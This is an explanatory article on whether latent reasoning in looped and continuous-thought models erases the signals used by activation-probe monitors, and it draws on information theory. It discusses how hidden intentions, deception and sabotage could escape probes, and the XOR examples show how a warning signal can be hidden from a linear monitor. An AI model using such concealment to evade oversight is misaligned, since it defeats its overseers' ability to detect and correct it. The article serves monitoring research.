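# Does extra latent computation erase the signals that activation monitors rely on?

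## Activation monitors and models that compute without writing

An activation monitor is a small classifier that runs alongside a large language model. It takes the internal numbers that the model computes while processing a request, and outputs a score that rises when those numbers resemble the ones that harmful requests, deceptive answers or other trouble produced in training. Monitors add little computation, because the model has to compute the numbers anyway, and they need no written explanation from the model. Most current models do their long reasoning in text, which a person or a second model can read. Monitoring without text has begun to matter because some newer designs do more of this reasoning internally, by running the same layers repeatedly or by passing forward a vector in place of a written word. That internal reasoning leaves no text to read, so the monitor may be most of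 what an overseer has left. Whether the extra internal steps also erase the signals that the monitor detects depends on how these models move information around.

### Hidden states

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. A transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The vector at one token position after a given layer is called a hidden state.

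Each layer makes two additions to a running vector called the residual stream. One comes from attention, which mixes in information from earlier positions, and the other from a feed-forward network, which works on one position at a time. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) writes a layer as $(\mathrm{id} + \mathrm{FF}) \circ (\mathrm{id} + \mathrm{SA})$, where SA is attention, FF is the feed-forward network and id passes the input through unchanged. Because of the id terms, a layer adds to the residual stream rather than replacing it, so a feature that an early layer wrote can persist to the final layer unless something later cancels it.

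In each layer's attention step, the model computes a key vector and a value vector from every position's hidden state and caches them. A later position compares its own query vector with the cached keys and takes in the values in proportion to how well their keys match. Every later position can therefore use what the model computed at, for example, the third word of a prompt, but only through the keys and values cached for that word.

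After the last layer, a matrix $W$ converts the last hidden state $h_t$ into a probability for each token in the vocabulary, $\mathrm{softmax}(W h_t)$. The model picks one token and feeds it into the first layer as its newest input. In such a model, information flows up through the layers and forward along the text. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that it can return from a late layer to an early one only through a written token. Any long enough chain of dependent steps therefore has to pass through text at some point.

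### How a probe works and how researchers score it

A probe is a classifier that someone trains on hidden states to predict a property, such as whether the request is harmful. The usual kind is linear. It computes

$$p = \sigma(w^\top h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $h$ is the hidden state, $w$ is a learned vector of the same length, $b$ is a learned constant and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. To train it, researchers run the model on labelled examples, save the hidden states from a chosen layer, and adjust $w$ and $b$ until $p$ is high on the positive examples and low on the rest. The model's own weights stay as they were. Geometrically, $w$ is a direction in the space of hidden states, and the score depends only on how far $h$ lies along it.

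A conversation contains many hidden states, so the designer also has to decide which ones to use. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, use a layer from the middle of the model, and their simplest probe averages the linear score over all tokens. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, settled on layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B. The single-token probes in *Telling FIBS* (2026) use only one late token in the conversation, but there is one probe per layer and the final score averages across layers. Each of these monitors misses any signal that is present only in hidden states it does not use.

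Suppose a probe gives four harmful requests the scores 0.95, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30, and five harmless ones the scores 0.70, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. An operator who flags everything above 0.5 catches three of the four harmful requests and wrongly flags one of the five harmless ones, a detection rate of 75% at a false-positive rate of 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 removes the false alarm but catches only two of the four harmful requests. AUROC, the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false-positive rate, summarises performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The harmful request scores higher in seventeen of the twenty possible pairs here, so the AUROC is 0.85, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

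A probe can have a high AUROC and still be impractical as an alarm. The best probe of McKenzie and colleagues averaged above 0.95 on their development data, but in their tests it caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations at a false-positive rate of 1%. That rate would still produce 10,000 false flags a day on a service with a million harmless requests a day. They therefore propose using the probe as a first filter that sends uncertain cases to a slower classifier that takes more compute.

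Researchers have trained probes to detect a fairly wide range of things. Google has deployed probes for cyber-misuse in Gemini. McKenzie's group looked for conversations in which bad advice could do serious damage. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) caught 95–99% of deceptive responses at a 1% false-positive rate on ordinary chat, but judged the method too weak to be a robust defence. *Telling FIBS* covers sabotage and deception that the model never puts into words. Anthropic built probes that predict when a "sleeper agent", a model with a deliberately implanted hidden behaviour, is about to act on it.

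### Three ways to spend more computation

A developer who wants a finished model to work harder on a problem can let it write more. With $e(\cdot)$ for the table that turns a token into its input vector, each step of written reasoning is

$$x_{t+1} \sim \mathrm{softmax}(W h_t), \qquad \text{next input} = e(x_{t+1}).$$

When a model reasons in text, the only information that passes from its last layer back to its first at each step is the token it chose. A monitor has the most data in this case, because it can use the text as well as the hidden state at every layer for every reasoning token.

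Looping is the second method: the model applies one block of layers several times before it produces a token. Ouro, a family of models from Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, reruns its entire stack $\mathcal{M}$:

$$h^{(0)} = \mathrm{emb}(x), \qquad h^{(t)} = \mathcal{M}(h^{(t-1)}).$$

Here $h^{(t)}$ stands for the hidden states at all positions after $t$ loops. Training used four loops. The output head can turn the state after any loop into a prediction. A small exit gate estimates at each loop whether to stop, so the model can use fewer loops for easy tokens.

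Huginn, from Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, loops only its middle. Two opening layers (the prelude $P$) encode the prompt, four core layers $R$ repeat, and two closing layers (the coda $C$) produce the prediction $p$:

$$e = P(x), \quad s_0 \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I), \quad s_i = R(e, s_{i-1}), \quad p = C(s_r).$$

In these equations, $e$ is the encoded prompt, not the token table. The state $s_0$ is random noise, and the core receives $e$ again on every pass. During training, the number of loops $r$ varied randomly, averaging 32. Geiping and colleagues chose this design so that the state would settle in the same place regardless of the starting noise. A fixed point is a state that another loop leaves unchanged.

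*Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) names the two designs. Ouro is a carry loop, in which the prompt enters once and only the hidden states carry it forward. Huginn is a re-read loop, in which the encoded prompt enters again at every pass. The table below lists the shapes of the models examined in the paper. Its last column gives the total number of layers applied, counting repeats, at the loop count used in training.

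| Model | Loop | Layers inside the loop | Layers outside | Numbers per hidden state | Loops in training | Layer passes per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | carry | 24 | none | 2,048 | 4 | 96 |
| Ouro-2.6B | carry | 48 | none | 2,048 | 4 | 192 |
| LoopUS-1.7B | carry | 25 | 3 | 2,048 | up to 20 | up to 503 |
| Parcae-1.3B | re-read | 8 | 16 | 1,536 | 8 on average | 80 |
| Rec-OLMo | re-read | 6 | 8 | 2,048 | 16 on average | 104 |
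| Huginn-0125 | re-read | 4 | 4 | 5,280 | 32 on average | 132 |

In either kind of loop, a monitor can read the hidden state after each pass and after each layer within a pass. These states exist only while the computation runs, so an operator who wants the full sequence has to record each state as the model produces it.

The third method keeps the token-by-token rhythm of written reasoning and drops the tokens. In Coconut, which Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, the final hidden state at one position becomes the input at the next:

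$$\text{next input} = h_t \quad \text{in place of} \quad e(x_{t+1}).$$

Each such vector is a continuous thought. Hao and colleagues train the model in stages. It first learns from ordinary written solutions. At stage $k$, they replace the first $k$ written steps with continuous thoughts and score the model only on the remaining text. *CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses six continuous thoughts and passes each through a small network and a normalisation step before feeding it back. Training takes a single stage, in which one model solves each problem twice, once with written steps and once with continuous thoughts. A penalty pulls the model's hidden states just before the answer in the continuous-thought solution towards those in the written one.

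Unlike a loop iteration, a continuous thought occupies its own token position. The prompt's keys and values stay in the cache, so every later thought can attend to the prompt and all earlier thoughts. In that respect, Coconut and CODI are closer to Huginn than to Ouro. For each thought, a monitor can read the final hidden state and the intermediate layers at that position, but there is no text between thoughts.

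### The case for worrying

Opaque serial depth is one measure of how much computation a model does without writing it out. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines it as the length of the longest chain of elementary operations that does not pass through something a person can interpret, such as a written token. The paper puts it at no more than 11,662 for Gemma 3 27B, an ordinary transformer. More written reasoning barely raises the figure, since each token breaks the chain, but loops and continuous thoughts multiply it. Redwood Research's *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* calculates the depth of a looped model as the depth of one pass times the number of loops. For Coconut, it multiplies the depth of one pass by the number of latent steps.

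Latent computation of this kind can't be read as text, and *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) names activation probes as one alternative. The worry is that the same latent computation that makes probes necessary may also make them fail. Training rewards these models for their eventual output, so the last hidden state before an answer needs to hold what the answer requires, but the objective doesn't reward keeping anything else. If each additional step moves the state closer to encoding only the output, two computations that end in the same words should end in nearly the same state, however differently they began. A monitor could then miss a model that considers something harmful before giving an innocuous reply, which is the case where monitoring would be most useful. *Ulterior Motives* (Ramjee, 2026) proposes convergence on the output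 as one explanation for a signal that fades over successive thoughts in a small Coconut-style model.

The argument is stronger for some properties than for others. A model that refuses harmful requests has to represent harmfulness in some form up to the point of refusal, so training favors keeping that signal. Training doesn't favor keeping a signal of a hidden intention that has no effect on the output. Settling also doesn't necessarily erase information about the prompt. Huginn's fixed point depends on the encoded prompt, so the states for two prompts can settle at different points and remain distinguishable.

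### What "erased" can mean

A probe that works on early states can fail on late ones for at least three different reasons, which call for different responses. The failure alone doesn't show that the computation erased the signal.

The late states may no longer carry any information about the property, meaning the mutual information between the two has fallen to zero. The states then look the same whether or not the property holds, so no classifier could tell the cases apart.

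The signal may instead be present in a form that the probe cannot use. Suppose the hidden state contains two features that can each be on or off, and a request is harmful when exactly one of them is on. The state determines the label, but no single direction separates the two classes. If the four combinations are equally common, the best linear probe does no better than chance, while a small neural network would easily separate the classes.

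The signal may instead have moved. It may lie along a different direction from the one the probe learned, which could easily happen if a monitor was trained on Ouro's fourth loop and then run on tokens that exit at the second. It may also be in an earlier state. For example, the last latent thought might contain no information about the property while the first, a few positions back, still contains all of it.

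Retraining the probe is the easiest way to tell these apart. If the old probe fails on late states but a new linear probe trained on them succeeds, the direction changed and the information survived. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026), in *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models*, fit a separate probe after each loop partly for this reason, and Ramjee does so for each continuous thought. The scores also show whether an earlier state carries a signal that the last one lacks. If a new linear probe fails but a more flexible one succeeds, the information was present in a form that a linear probe could not extract.

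Showing that information is gone is much harder, because a failed probe shows only that this probe, trained on this much data, could not detect it. Comparing the states directly would give better evidence. If two prompts drive a carry loop to identical states at every position, all later loops must be identical too, so the difference between the prompts is lost from then on. The states must match at every position because attention can restore to one position information kept at another. In a re-read loop, even a complete match would not show that the difference is permanently lost, because the next pass reads the prompt again.

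A probe's success also needs checking, because a probe that still works after thirty loops may be detecting only wording that survived from the prompt. It should be compared with a probe trained on the input alone. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* reports that probes lost between 8 and 38 points of AUROC (on a scale of 100) after the removal of text that gave the behaviour away. In *When Depth Adds Nothing*, Fatima trained probes at every loop of a tiny looped model and got a perfect AUROC each time, but probes on the input embedding, before any loop had run, also scored perfectly.

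## What the data processing inequality proves

The first meaning of "erased", that the information is gone, has an exact definition in information theory. The best mathematical support for the worry that extra steps erase signals is a theorem from the same field, the data processing inequality. According to this theorem, processing can't create information about the original input and may destroy some. The theorem applies only when each step depends on nothing but the previous step's result. Only some looped models meet that condition, and whether the theorem applies also depends on which hidden states the monitor reads.

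### Information in bits

Entropy measures how uncertain the value of a variable is. If $Y$ takes the value $y$ with probability $p(y)$, its entropy is

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y).$$

A label that is equally likely to be "harmful" or "harmless" has an entropy of 1 bit. If 95% of requests are harmless, the entropy is only 0.286 bits, because a guess of "harmless" is nearly always right. Write $H(Y \mid Z)$ for the average uncertainty about $Y$ that remains for someone who knows $Z$. The mutual information is the reduction:

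$$I(Y;Z) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid Z).$$

Suppose the label is balanced and $Z$ is a single bit in a hidden state that matches the label 95% of the time. Knowing $Z$ reduces uncertainty about the label from 1 bit to 0.286 bits, so $Z$ holds 0.714 bits of information about the label.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information measures* proves that a one-to-one function of $Z$ leaves mutual information unchanged. Applying the same rotation to every hidden state would therefore lose no information, though it could ruin a probe trained on the old directions. Mutual information also limits how accurate any monitor can be. Xie derives Fano's inequality in *Lecture 4*. For a balanced two-way label, it implies that a classifier with error rate $P_e$ must satisfy $H(P_e) \ge 1 - I(Y;Z)$, where $H(P_e)$ is the entropy of an event with that probability. With 0.714 bits of mutual information, no classifier can have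 an error rate below 5%.

### The theorem and its proof

Three variables form a Markov chain, $A \to B \to C$, if $C$ depends on $A$ only through $B$. The data processing inequality says that in such a chain

$$I(A;C) \le I(A;B).$$

The proof takes two lines. It expands the information that $B$ and $C$ together hold about $A$ in two different orders:

$$I(A;B,C) = I(A;C) + I(A;B \mid C) = I(A;B) + I(A;C \mid B).$$

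The last term is zero because $C$ contains no information about $A$ beyond what is already in $B$. Mutual information is never negative, so $I(A;B)$ is at least as large as $I(A;C)$. The two are equal exactly when $I(A;B \mid C) = 0$, which means that $C$ contains all the information about $A$ that is in $B$.

The inequality often holds with equality, meaning that processing loses no information about the quantity of interest. If someone tosses a bent coin a hundred times to estimate its bias, the number of heads holds as much information about the bias as the full sequence does, even though nobody could reconstruct the sequence from that number. Similarly, a hidden state could lose most of a prompt's wording but keep all the information about whether the request is harmful. Xie sums up the theorem by saying that processing "may (or may not) lose information".

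Random noise at every step forces a decline. In the third column below, the first state holds the harmful/harmless bit with a 5% chance of error, and each later step copies the previous state's bit with a 5% chance of flipping it, so errors accumulate. In the last column, each step instead overwrites the state with a fresh reading of the original label, with the same 5% chance of error.

| Steps | Chance that a copied bit is wrong | Bits left after copying | Bits left with fresh readings |
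|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 0.714 | 0.714 |
| 2 | 9.5% | 0.547 | 0.714 |
| 3 | 13.6% | 0.428 | 0.714 |
| 10 | 32.6% | 0.090 | 0.714 |

MIT OpenCourseWare also gives a sharper version of the inequality for this kind of noise. A step that flips a bit with probability $\delta$ passes on at most a fraction $(1-2\delta)^2$ of the information, or 81% here. But a loop in a trained model applies a fixed function rather than flipping bits at random, so it loses information only when it maps two different states to the same one.

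### Which hidden states form a chain

Ouro's loops satisfy the condition if we take the hidden states at all token positions together. After the prompt $x$ has entered, each loop works only from the previous loop's states, so

$$I(x;h^{(0)}) \ge I(x;h^{(1)}) \ge I(x;h^{(2)}) \ge \dots$$

Information about the prompt can't increase from one loop to the next, and neither can information about any property of the prompt, such as whether it asks for something harmful. But the inequality allows both to stay constant. A carry loop that never maps two different prompts to the same state keeps all the information for as long as it runs.

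The inequality also helps to interpret experiments in which a signal seems to vanish and come back. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) gave Ouro-2.6B a riddle about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot" and tracked the concept *Italy*, which the prompt never mentions. They fitted linear maps that predict how a change to one hidden state affects a later one. The maps carried *Italy* from the middle of a loop to its end, but not from one loop into the next, even though the concept was present in both loops. Wang and Reid describe the concept as destroyed at the boundary and derived again. But only the hidden states cross the boundary, so they must have held whatever the next loop needed to arrive at *Italy*. In terms of mutual information, then, the signal changed form at the boundary without losing anything essential.

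Huginn's loops don't form a chain, because the prompt influences each state $s_i$ directly through its encoding $e$ as well as through the previous state. The term that vanished in the proof, here $I(x; s_i \mid s_{i-1})$, is no longer zero, so information about the prompt can rise from one state to the next. In Huginn it must rise at least once, because the random starting state $s_0$ contains no information about the prompt.

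The theorem doesn't guarantee that a re-read loop keeps its information either, and there is some reason to expect its states to hold less. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part I* (2026) compares matched 730-million-parameter models with and without the repeated input, and finds the clearest gains from repeating it on tasks that depend heavily on context or instructions in the prompt. The paper's explanation is that a direct path to the input reduces the need for the changing state to carry everything relevant. A feature of the prompt could then be missing from $s_i$ while the model still has full access to it. A monitor can avoid this by also reading $e$, since the pair $(e, s_i)$ always holds at least as much information about the prompt as $e$ alone. The survey *Looped Transformers* (2026) distinguishes models that preserve access to the input from ones, such as MeSH, that also update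 a separate memory buffer across loops. A probe on the main state would miss anything held only in the buffer.

The states at any single token position don't form the chain that the inequality requires, even in Ouro, because attention brings in information from other positions. Before the first layer, the state at the last position reflects only the last token and its position. Attention then adds information from earlier tokens, so this state usually holds more information about the prompt at first. It can later lose some of that information without any loss to the model, if the same information remains at other positions. Continuous thoughts can also attend to the prompt, so the last thought in Coconut may hold more information about it than the first. The signal available to a monitor that reads one position can therefore grow or shrink, and the data processing inequality doesn't predict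 which will happen.

The choice of property also matters. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that hidden states carry information about the model's weights, such as a disposition that fine-tuning introduced, which a transcript may not contain. A looped model applies its weights again on every pass, so if the question is which of two fine-tuned versions is running, even a carry loop can gain information about the answer with each pass. It can't gain information this way if the model's weights are known and fixed.

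### The last state and the whole trajectory

So far the comparison has been between single moments, but an operator can save the states from every loop. The same expansion that proved the theorem gives

$$I(x;h^{(0)},\dots,h^{(t+1)}) = I(x;h^{(0)},\dots,h^{(t)}) + I(x;h^{(t+1)} \mid h^{(0)},\dots,h^{(t)}).$$

The added term can't be negative, so adding a state never reduces the trajectory's information about the label, whatever the architecture. In the copying example, the tenth state alone holds 0.090 bits, but the ten states together hold 0.714 because they include the first. If each state were instead a fresh reading of the label with independent errors, two states together would hold 0.880 bits, and more readings would bring the total closer to 1.

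An operator who worries about losing information over many loops could therefore avoid the loss by recording every state, but the monitor would have to handle much more data. Saving one state after each loop produces 8,192 numbers per token for Ouro-1.4B, which runs four loops, and 168,960 for Huginn at 32 loops. The guarantee also applies only to mutual information, not to usable information, which is what a given kind of probe can extract. A small probe with limited training data may do worse when most of its extra inputs are irrelevant.

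### Do language models ever merge two prompts?

Since a fixed function loses information only by merging states, it matters whether real models do this. Many parts of a transformer look as though they should. Normalisation, for example, discards the overall scale of a vector. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that an ordinary decoder-only transformer nonetheless gives different prompts different hidden states. "Injective" means exactly that: no two inputs share an output. If $r(s;\theta_T)$ is the final hidden state at the last token of prompt $s$, after $T$ training steps, then with probability one

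$$s \ne s' \;\Rightarrow\; r(s;\theta_T) \ne r(s';\theta_T).$$

The theorem assumes a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length. The starting weights must come from a continuous random distribution, and training must consist of finitely many gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. Every component must also be real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness that common activation functions such as GELU satisfy.

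For any two prompts, the squared distance between their final states is a real-analytic function of the weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve drawn on a sheet of paper. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing weights that give the two prompts different final states. If the prompts differ at an earlier token, for instance, they set one attention head to attend almost entirely to the first mismatch. Randomly chosen weights therefore have zero probability of making the two states equal. Training doesn't make them equal either, because a gradient step can stretch and bend the space of weights but can't flatten a region with volume into a set without any. The result extends to all pairs of prompts at once because there are only finitely many.

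This is the equality case of the data processing inequality. The last state at the last position holds all the information about the prompt, including any label that the prompt determines. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails, missing information is not the cause. That is right in exact arithmetic, but it does not guarantee that any practical probe could find the label.

Their experiments agree with the theorem. They compared about 5 billion pairs of last-token states in each model, using 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text and code, and found no collisions at any layer. The collision threshold was a distance of one millionth, and in Llama-3.1-8B the closest pair was 0.001 apart at the first layer and 0.620 apart at the last. A second test appended every token in the vocabulary to each of the ten prompts with the closest states, which gave more than 343 billion pairs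 per model and again no collisions. The growth in distance over layers is weaker evidence than it appears. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) found that it mostly reflects longer vectors, and that relative to their length the states stay about equally far apart throughout the network.

Nikolaou and colleagues also recovered prompts from hidden states, using an algorithm called SIPIT that works from left to right. Given the tokens found so far, it tries candidates for the next one, runs the model on each, and keeps the candidate whose hidden state matches the observed one. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens, it recovered every token from the states of GPT-2 Small, in 28 seconds on average. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) describes a search that instead moves a continuous vector towards the target and picks a token only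 at the end. This method recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly, and 97.5% with more search steps and a wider choice of candidates. On a shared set of 100 prompts, SIPIT recovered all of them and the newer method recovered 96. Most of the newer method's errors were on frequent words like "the" and "of", whose embeddings lie close together, while it recovered names, digits and technical terms almost perfectly.

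These attacks need the model's weights and the hidden state at every position. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that the input can in principle be recovered from the last state alone, but they leave doing so efficiently to future work. The inversion results therefore offer less practical reassurance than the theorem about monitors that read a single state.

The theorem also doesn't automatically apply to looped models. A loop forces several layers to share weights, and such settings have zero volume among all possible weight settings, so a result about "almost all weights" could exclude all of them. The argument may well carry over, because a fixed number of loops is still a composition of finitely many smooth functions, but someone would have to show that shared weights can separate each pair of prompts and that training preserves the separation.

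### Rounding and contraction

The theorem doesn't account for the limited precision with which computers store hidden states. Von Strauss notes that real training doesn't strictly meet the theorem's assumptions, because it moves weights on a finite grid. With limited precision, some long prompts must collide, meaning they produce the same hidden state, because there are more possible prompts than states. A state of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each can take at most $2^{65{,}536}$ values. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, there are more possible sequences than that once the length passes roughly 3,900 tokens. Nearly all of those sequences are gibberish, so this doesn't mean that two realistic prompts ever collide.

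How much a set of states can be rounded before two of them merge depends on the distance $m$ between the closest two. Von Strauss proves that the states stay distinct under any disturbance smaller than $m/2$, and that some disturbance just above this size merges the closest two. If each state has $d$ numbers, rounding each number to a grid with spacing below $m/\sqrt{d}$ therefore keeps the states distinct. He rounded saved states from several Llama and Qwen models and found no collisions at 8 bits or in the original 16-bit states. At 4 bits, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had 1,713 colliding pairs, mostly in deeper layers. Because he rounded copies of the states after the run, the errors never passed through later layers. In a looped model run at low precision, the errors would enter the next pass, which could make collisions more or less likely depending on how the loop changes small differences.

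A loop that shrinks differences is contractive. The simplest one is

$$h' = 0.5\,h.$$

Two states that start 1 apart are 0.5 apart after one loop and about 0.001 apart after ten. The map is injective at every step, so in exact arithmetic the mutual information never falls. But by von Strauss's result, the disturbance the pair can tolerate shrinks from 0.5 to about 0.0005. Noise of fixed size, or rounding to a fixed grid, would soon make the states indistinguishable. A model could therefore satisfy the injectivity theorem at every finite number of loops and still lose the signal in practice.

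Adding the prompt back at each pass changes the outcome. Let

$$h' = 0.5\,h + e, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad h_n = 0.5^n h_0 + 2(1 - 0.5^n)\,e.$$

A difference of 1 in the starting state $h_0$ still fades to about 0.001 in ten loops, while a difference of 1 in the prompt term $e$ grows to 1.998 and approaches 2. Rounding then erases what remains of the starting state. If $e = 1$ and two copies start at 0 and 1, both equal exactly 2 after nine loops in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format with eight significant binary digits, and no probe could tell them apart. Two prompts with different values of $e$ remain easy to distinguish.

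Some real models contain an equation of this form. Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, write a looped model as

$$h_{t+1} = A h_t + B e + \mathcal{R}(h_t, e),$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ contains the nonlinear work of the transformer layers. They found that training runs diverged when the spectral radius of $A$, the size of its largest eigenvalue, reached 1 or more, and designed Parcae to keep it below 1. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, measured values of 0.48, 0.45 and 0.52 in three ordinary models that other researchers had converted to re-read loops, close to the 0.5 of the example. These figures describe only the linear part, and $\mathcal{R}$ may preserve or amplify differences that $A$ shrinks. Huginn's value is 0.24, but the equation doesn't strictly apply to it because Huginn normalises its state.

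For a loop without repeated input, Blayney and colleagues give $A = I$, so the residual connection passes the old state through unchanged. The example $h' = 0.5h$ shows what could go wrong in a carry loop, but it doesn't describe the residual connection's default behaviour well. Any shrinking would have to come from the nonlinear layers or from normalisation.

A re-read loop doesn't always preserve the whole prompt term. If $B$ maps some feature of $e$ to zero, that feature never enters the state through re-reading. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) describes another problem in Parcae. The part of the old state that lies along the injected input can amplify or cancel that input, so how much of the input a settled state retains depends on the state itself. The paper's fix is to remove that part before adding the input.

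Wang and Reid tested the same contrast in Huginn by swapping the prompt's encoding for another at various points in a 16-loop run. They used three pairs of prompts that differed in one word and swapped in both directions. The output switched to the new prompt's answer in all 30 configurations, even when the swap came at loop 12, and the old answer faded from the state within about two loops. When they instead cut off the encoding at loop 8, the answer the state had held fell to chance almost at once. Some of that collapse may be malfunction, because training never included a run with the encoding cut off, but the old answer also faded quickly after a swap, which supplies a valid encoding throughout. Huginn's state seems to hold an answer for 16 loops because the model keeps recomputing it from the prompt. A warning sign that the model recomputes from the prompt on every pass should last equally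 long, but a trace of something that happened only in an early pass could be unreadable two loops later.

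## Information that a probe can actually use

Even a hidden state that determines the whole prompt may be useless to a monitor that computes one weighted sum. Mutual information counts everything that a classifier with unlimited computing power could recover. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, use encryption as an example. Given unlimited time, anyone could work out a message from its encrypted version, so both versions have the same mutual information with the message's topic. An ordinary text classifier could predict the topic from the message but would learn almost nothing from the encrypted version. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, give a simpler example. If every possible sentence had its own number, that number would have as much mutual information with any property of the sentence as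 a language model's hidden states do.

### Counting only what a given classifier can extract

Xu and colleagues define a quantity that depends on the classifier as well as the data. It starts from a predictive family $\mathcal{V}$, the set of classifiers that an observer may use, such as all linear probes. Each classifier $f$ in the family turns a hidden state $h$ into a probability for each value of the label $Y$. The family must also let the observer ignore $h$ and give a constant answer, which a linear probe does when its weights are zero. The uncertainty that remains after seeing $h$ is the lowest average log loss that any classifier in the family can reach:

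$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid h) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[h](Y)\big].$$

Usable information, which Xu and colleagues call $\mathcal{V}$-information, is the improvement over the best constant answer:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(h \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid h).$$

If the set of allowed classifiers $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, usable information is ordinary mutual information. For linear probes, it is the entropy of the label minus the log loss of the best linear probe. If half of all requests are harmful and some linear probe has an average loss of 0.3 bits, linear probes can use at least 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 bits. They can't use more than the mutual information, because restricting the classifiers can't lower the best achievable loss.

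Computation can increase usable information. Suppose a layer applies a function $t$ to the hidden state. A linear probe on the result computes $w^\top t(h) + b$, which may be a highly nonlinear function of $h$. The layer has then done part of the classification at no cost to the probe. The gain has a limit:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(t(h) \to Y) \;\le\; I(Y;t(h)) \;\le\; I(Y;h).$$

The right-hand inequality is the data processing inequality, which still holds. The layer can only make usable what was already present.

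Computation can also hide information. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) develops the idea that information depends on the observer's computing power, using pseudorandom generators as one example. Without the secret seed, an observer with realistic computing time cannot distinguish a strong generator's output from coin tosses, although the seed determines every bit. In principle, a network could therefore keep a signal intact but make it unreadable to every monitor with realistic computing time.

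### Two examples with XOR

In the earlier example, a request is harmful when exactly one of two independent, balanced bits $a$ and $b$ is 1. The label is therefore the exclusive or (XOR) of the two bits, $Y = a \oplus b$, and the hidden state $(a,b)$ holds the full 1 bit of information about $Y$.

A linear probe can use none of this information. The harmful states are $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$, the harmless ones are $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, and both pairs average to $(0.5, 0.5)$. At zero weights, the slope of the log loss is proportional to the difference between these two averages, so it is zero. The log loss of a linear probe is convex, so a point with zero slope minimizes it. The best linear probe therefore outputs 0.5 for every state.

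The AUROC is also exactly 0.5, whatever the weights. But a probe that flags any state with at least one bit on has an accuracy of 75%, as a commenter notes in the discussion of *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*. That accuracy is therefore no evidence that a probe has found the XOR.

Now let the next layer compute

$$c = \max(0,\, a+b) - 2\max(0,\, a+b-1)$$

and add it to the state as a third coordinate. This $c$ is 1 when exactly one bit is on and 0 otherwise, so a probe that reads only $c$ makes no mistakes. The mutual information is still 1 bit, but the information that a linear probe can use has risen from 0 bits to 1.

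A layer can also hide a signal from a linear probe without erasing it. Let $s$ be a warning bit that a monitor reads directly, and let $k$ be an unrelated, balanced bit in the next coordinate. Suppose a layer replaces $(s,k)$ with $(s \oplus k,\, k)$. Applying the same operation again restores the original state, so no information is lost. But the states with $s=1$ are now $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and those with $s=0$ are $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, which is the same arrangement that the probe could not separate before. The AUROC of the best linear probe falls from 1 to 0.5. A small neural network that reads both coordinates could still recover $s$ perfectly, and so could the model's next layer.

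Linear probes fall to chance only when $k$ is 1 for half of requests. If $k$ is 1 for 10% of requests, the best linear AUROC is 0.90, and at 30% it is 0.70. A layer would have to make the class averages equal along every direction to hide a signal completely from linear probes, and ordinary training doesn't obviously reward that.

Real hidden states have thousands of coordinates, which makes complete concealment even less likely. The LessWrong discussion is about evidence that linear probes can often read XORs of unrelated features in language models. If a state contains $s \oplus k$ and $k$, and the model also happens to represent their XOR, a probe can still read $s$. One commenter suggested that these XORs arise through interference, because the model computes each feature slightly differently when the other is present. The evidence is mixed. Another contributor's probes exceeded 90% accuracy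 on each of two features but reached at most 75% on their XOR, which is no better than flagging every state with at least one of the features. A third conjectured that recurrent models would compute fewer of these incidental combinations, in which case the toy example would describe looped models better than ordinary ones.

### What does a successful probe measure?

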